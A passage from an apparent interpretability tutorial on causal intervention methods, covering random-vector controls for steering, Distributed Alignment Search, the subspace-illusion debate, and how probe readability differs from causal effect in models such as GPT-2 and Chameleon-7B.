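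*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* shows why steering experiments need random vectors as a control. The researchers computed the difference between the average text and image representations in Chameleon-7B, a model trained on both. Removing this direction at layer 5 lowered accuracy on written navigation problems from 47.2 to 34.0 per cent. Adding a multiple of it at layer 6 raised accuracy by 8 percentage points, to 42.0 per cent. But random vectors of the same length raised accuracy by 6.8 points on average, with a standard deviation of 6.8, so the 8-point gain is not evidence that this direction matters.

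### Fitting a direction to the outcomes of interventions

The experimenter can also search for the direction that makes interchanges work best. Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this in four steps.

1. Start with a random unit vector u.
2. Perform the interchange along u for many pairs of base and source inputs.
3. Compare the network's outputs with the answers that the rules predict, and adjust u by gradient descent to reduce the error.
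4. Repeat until the error stops falling, then measure interchange accuracy on new pairs.

DAS finds a subspace by fitting several orthogonal vectors and swapping the positions along all of them. Emneby and colleagues compared their probes with causal fits made using DAS.

A direction chosen for its effect can have a larger effect than the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain why. Let z be the network's preference for the source's answer over the base's, let g be the gradient of z with respect to the activation, and let Δ = h_s − h_b. For small changes, copying the whole activation changes z by g·Δ, and an interchange along u changes it by

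(u·Δ)(g·u).

Over a full set of orthogonal directions, these effects add up to g·Δ. For example, if Δ = (1, 1) and g = (3, −1), swapping the first entry changes z by 3, swapping the second changes it by −1, and swapping both changes it by 2. Swapping only the first entry has a larger effect than swapping both because the second entry's effect partly cancels the first's.

For a single pair, the direction with the largest effect lies halfway between g and Δ. If θ is the angle between g and Δ, the effect of this direction is ‖g‖‖Δ‖(1 + cos θ)/2, whereas the effect of copying the whole activation is ‖g‖‖Δ‖cos θ. The best direction therefore has 1.5 times the effect of the whole activation at 60° and 3.4 times at 80°. At 90°, copying the whole activation does nothing, but the halfway direction still changes the output.

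Tanyel and Ayvaz measured this excess at the last state before the output, where copying the whole state has the same effect as replacing the input. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, a DAS direction for the sentiment of film reviews had three times that effect. Across six small models, the ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. The objective used to train these directions keeps rewarding larger effects. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the objective, to target the effect of replacing the input, most of the excess disappeared. A larger effect is therefore not evidence that DAS has isolated the variable more cleanly.

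Copying the whole activation is a useful reference because it involves no fitting, but it can understate a variable's importance when the variable is present at several positions. In one of the film reviews, two words differed between base and source, and copying the activation at either word alone moved the answer only about half as far as copying the entire layer.

### The subspace illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, described what can go wrong when the whole activation has no effect. Their toy network turns a number x into three hidden units, h = (x, 0, x), and outputs

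y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x.

The first unit tracks x but doesn't affect the output. The second could change the output but is always 0, so it is called dormant. Only the third carries x to the output.

Let the base input be x = 1 and the source input be x = 5, and swap along u = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the first two units. The base and source activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), and the swap changes the base activation to (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if x had been changed to 5. The swap turned a difference in the first unit into a change in the second, which affects the output, but the network never computes its output this way on ordinary inputs. This is the 90° case for those two units because the direction that varies with the input is orthogonal to the direction that affects the output.

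A test for the same problem in GPT-2 Small used sentences such as "When Ann and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Ann". The variable was whether the repeated name, here "Tom", came first or second in the opening clause. Successfully swapping the variable's value makes the model prefer the repeated name.

They fitted one DAS direction in the hidden units of layer 8's MLP and another in the residual stream after that layer. An MLP is the part of a transformer layer that processes each position separately, and earlier work had found that this one contributes little to the task. They then split each direction into a part that affects later components and a part that does not. The split is exact for the MLP, but for the residual stream they approximated it using the three attention heads most responsible for the task.

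The table gives the percentage by which each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name, followed by interchange accuracy. A reduction above 100 per cent means the average preference reversed.

| What they swapped | MLP: reduction | MLP: accuracy | Residual stream: reduction | Residual stream: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
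| Only the part that later components read | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Only the part that they ignore | 0% | 0.0% | 13.9% | 0.4% |

Removing the ignored part of the MLP direction eliminated most of its effect, as the toy network would suggest. Swapping the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the correct answer. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect after the same removal. It also had a cosine of 0.78 with the direction the three attention heads were most sensitive to, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

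Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern for facts in the larger GPT2-XL. Swapping a fitted direction in an MLP could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect disappeared when they removed the ignored part of the direction. They argue this may explain why researchers can edit a fact by changing a layer's weights even when other evidence suggests the layer does not store it.

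### The reply, and the checks that both sides accept

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the check also rejects correct directions. In the toy network, the direction (0, 0, 1) carries the signal. It is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which does not affect the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which does. They calculate that swapping the value from x = 5 into a run on x = 1 along the second vector alone gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20 per cent of the effect remains.

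That result depends on the length of the vector. The interchange formula requires a unit vector, but (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of 0.45. With the unit vector (0, 2, 1)/√5, the positions of the two activations differ by 4/√5 and each unit of movement changes the output by √5, so the output rises by the full 4, from 1 to 5. Wu and colleagues say that when Makelov and colleagues rescale the vector, the loss becomes larger, but the rescaling removes the loss.

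The rescaled check does not expose the misleading direction either. The toy network has only one output, and the part of any direction that affects that output lies along (0, 2, 1), so (1, 1, 0)/√2 passes too. The toy network shows how the illusion arises, but it is too small to test whether the check works.

Wu and colleagues' broader argument does not depend on this calculation. Activations vary along directions that later components ignore, so a direction that a network uses may lie partly along ignored directions. The division into dormant and active units also depends on the choice of axes. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the toy network's hidden layer makes the misleading direction play the role of the correct one, but respond that the same rotation in a real model would have to mix activations from different components, such as an MLP and the residual stream.

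The two groups also disagree about how to score an intervention. Wu and colleagues regard an interchange accuracy of 4.2 per cent as a failure to find any structure, since GPT-2 performs the task with 91.6 per cent accuracy. In earlier work on another language model, they obtained an interchange accuracy of around 85 per cent even on inputs unlike the training data. Makelov and colleagues favour measuring how much the intervention reduces the model's preference for one answer over another, because several components may share a task. Three components that each removed half of that preference would together reverse the answer, although each alone would have an interchange accuracy close to zero.

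The direction in the residual stream passes both groups' tests. Its interchange accuracy is high on names and sentence templates that DAS did not train on, and most of its effect remains after the ignored part is removed. The MLP direction does badly on both tests. An experimenter testing a rule can therefore use both tests without deciding whether to call a failure an illusion.

### Flexible maps and untrained networks

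DAS assumes that the variable lies along straight directions. A more flexible method could transform the activation with a nonlinear, reversible function, swap one coordinate of the result, and transform it back. Sutter and colleagues showed in 2025 that a sufficiently flexible function can achieve high interchange accuracy even in a network with random weights. High accuracy with such a function therefore does not show that the network had learned the rule.

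A flexible fitted function, like a flexible probe, can compute the rule and the item from the information that a random network preserves. It can then output an activation from which the later layers happen to produce the predicted answer. The function has then solved the task, while the network has mostly stored information and turned activations into answers.

A linear map has much less freedom, but it can still learn part of the task. Tanyel and Ayvaz report that Sutter and colleagues observed linear maps sometimes reaching an interchange accuracy above the network's own accuracy. Makelov and colleagues replaced the weights of GPT-2's MLP with random ones and found a direction there with an even stronger effect than the one in the trained MLP. A successful linear interchange therefore need not depend on anything the chosen layer learned. Because the rest of GPT-2 was still trained, this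 result does not show that linear maps can fit an entirely random network.

Experimenters who use DAS should therefore repeat the fit on a network with random weights, using the same number of directions and training pairs. They can also choose the direction without using intervention results, for example by taking the difference between the class means. If swapping the value along that direction produces the predicted answers, the effect cannot be a product of optimising for those answers.

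### Where readability and effect come apart

Interventions and probes often give different results about where a variable matters. In the image network that Huang and Chang trained to count objects, probes read the count from the classification token with over 90 per cent accuracy by the middle layers. But replacing that token's activation with one from an image with a different count changed the network's answer only when the replacement was made in the final layers. Huang and Chang suggest that before then, attention was still writing new information into the token, which could overwrite the replacement.

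The middle layers' object patches affected the answer despite low probe accuracy, but they do not seem to carry the complete count. For an image with one rectangle, Huang and Chang inserted the rectangle's activation from an image with three objects. The answer rose from one to two at layers 7 and 8 but never reached three. Inserting several patches together from an image with four objects never produced an answer of four.

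In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested whether the parts of a direction that make it readable are also the parts that affect the model's output. As their probe, they used the general truth direction from Bürger and colleagues in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, after telling the model to answer factual questions falsely. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few learned directions called features, to obtain 16,384 features. They ranked the features by alignment with the probe and by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to them. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings.

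They then subtracted groups of features from the activations and counted how often the answer changed.

| What they removed | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| 16 to 54 features high in both rankings | 13–27% |
| The same number of features high only in the probe's ranking | 6% |
| Random features | 1% |
| The full truth direction | 18.1% |

Removing probe-only features shifted the probe's reading about five times as much as removing shared ones did, but changed fewer answers. The difference in answers changed was smaller when Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half the statements and tested them on the other half. In that test, removing shared features changed 12.2 per cent of answers and removing probe-only ones changed 8.5 per cent. Choosing features by sensitivity alone does not explain the result, because removing the most sensitive features changed only 5.4 per cent of answers.

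Of the 90 changed answers in one test, 86 went from "True" to "False", so removing the features mainly biased the model towards "False". This shows that the features affect the answer, but not that they represent whether a particular statement is true. Swapping the features' values between true and false statements would test that more directly, because if they do represent truth, answers should change in both directions.

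In Chameleon-7B, a probe using the whole activation distinguished navigation problems from logic problems with an accuracy of 1.000 at all 32 layers. Yet removing the text–image axis had its largest effect at layer 5, where it lowered accuracy on navigation by 27.6 percentage points and raised accuracy on logic by 5.6. At layer 20, removing it had almost no effect on navigation. The researchers attribute the perfect probe score to the different words used in the two tasks. The probe and the intervention therefore concern different variables, which makes the mismatch between their results weaker evidence than it first appears. Still, an experimenter cannot use a probe score that is perfect at every layer to choose where to intervene.

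The same researchers found the reverse in Qwen3-VL-8B. At layer 8, the text–image axis distinguished the two tasks with only 54.0 per cent accuracy, while random directions averaged 82.5 per cent. But removing the axis damaged spatial reasoning more than removing any of 100 random directions did.

### Controls for an interchange

As a control, the experimenter should add a random vector as long as the change that the real interchange makes. Swapping along a random unit vector moves an activation by only about ‖Δ‖/√d, where Δ is the difference between the two activations and d is the number of entries in each. In a layer with 4,096 entries, that is 1/64 of the distance between the activations, so almost any fitted direction would have a larger effect. In a similar comparison, the Chameleon researchers removed equal amounts of each activation along the text–image axis and along random directions.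 Removing the text–image axis reduced accuracy on navigation by 15.2 percentage points more than on logic, while for random directions the difference averaged −1.9 points.

An interchange copies the value along u from a real input, so that value occurs naturally, but its combination with the rest of the activation may not. In the toy network, the swap sets the dormant unit to 2, though it is 0 for every real input. The experimenter can detect this by comparing the altered activations in later layers with their range on ordinary inputs. Makelov and colleagues did this for GPT-2. Before the swap, the MLP's output barely differed between the two name orders along the direction that later heads read. After the swap, the difference was large and had the opposite sign.

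The pairs that test a fitted direction should differ from the training pairs in more than their random seed. Makelov and colleagues used new names, objects, places and sentence templates, and found that DAS could overfit when its training data contained only a few names. In the colour-or-shape task, the test pairs should use new cue wordings and include some pairs whose base and source have the same rule, where the swap should leave the answer unchanged.

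Finally, the altered network must still produce sensible output. Tiwari and colleagues checked that every response was still "True" or "False", and that the probabilities of possible next words had changed only slightly. This check matters for the Chameleon result, where accuracy on the navigation problems at layer 5 fell from 42.0 to 14.4 per cent. The problems ask whether a route returns to its starting point, so guessing would be right about half the time, and some of the drop may come from responses that were not valid answers. For the colour-or-shape network, the experimenter should count outputs other than "left" and "right" separately, because an interchange that makes the network stop giving either answer has not changed its rule.
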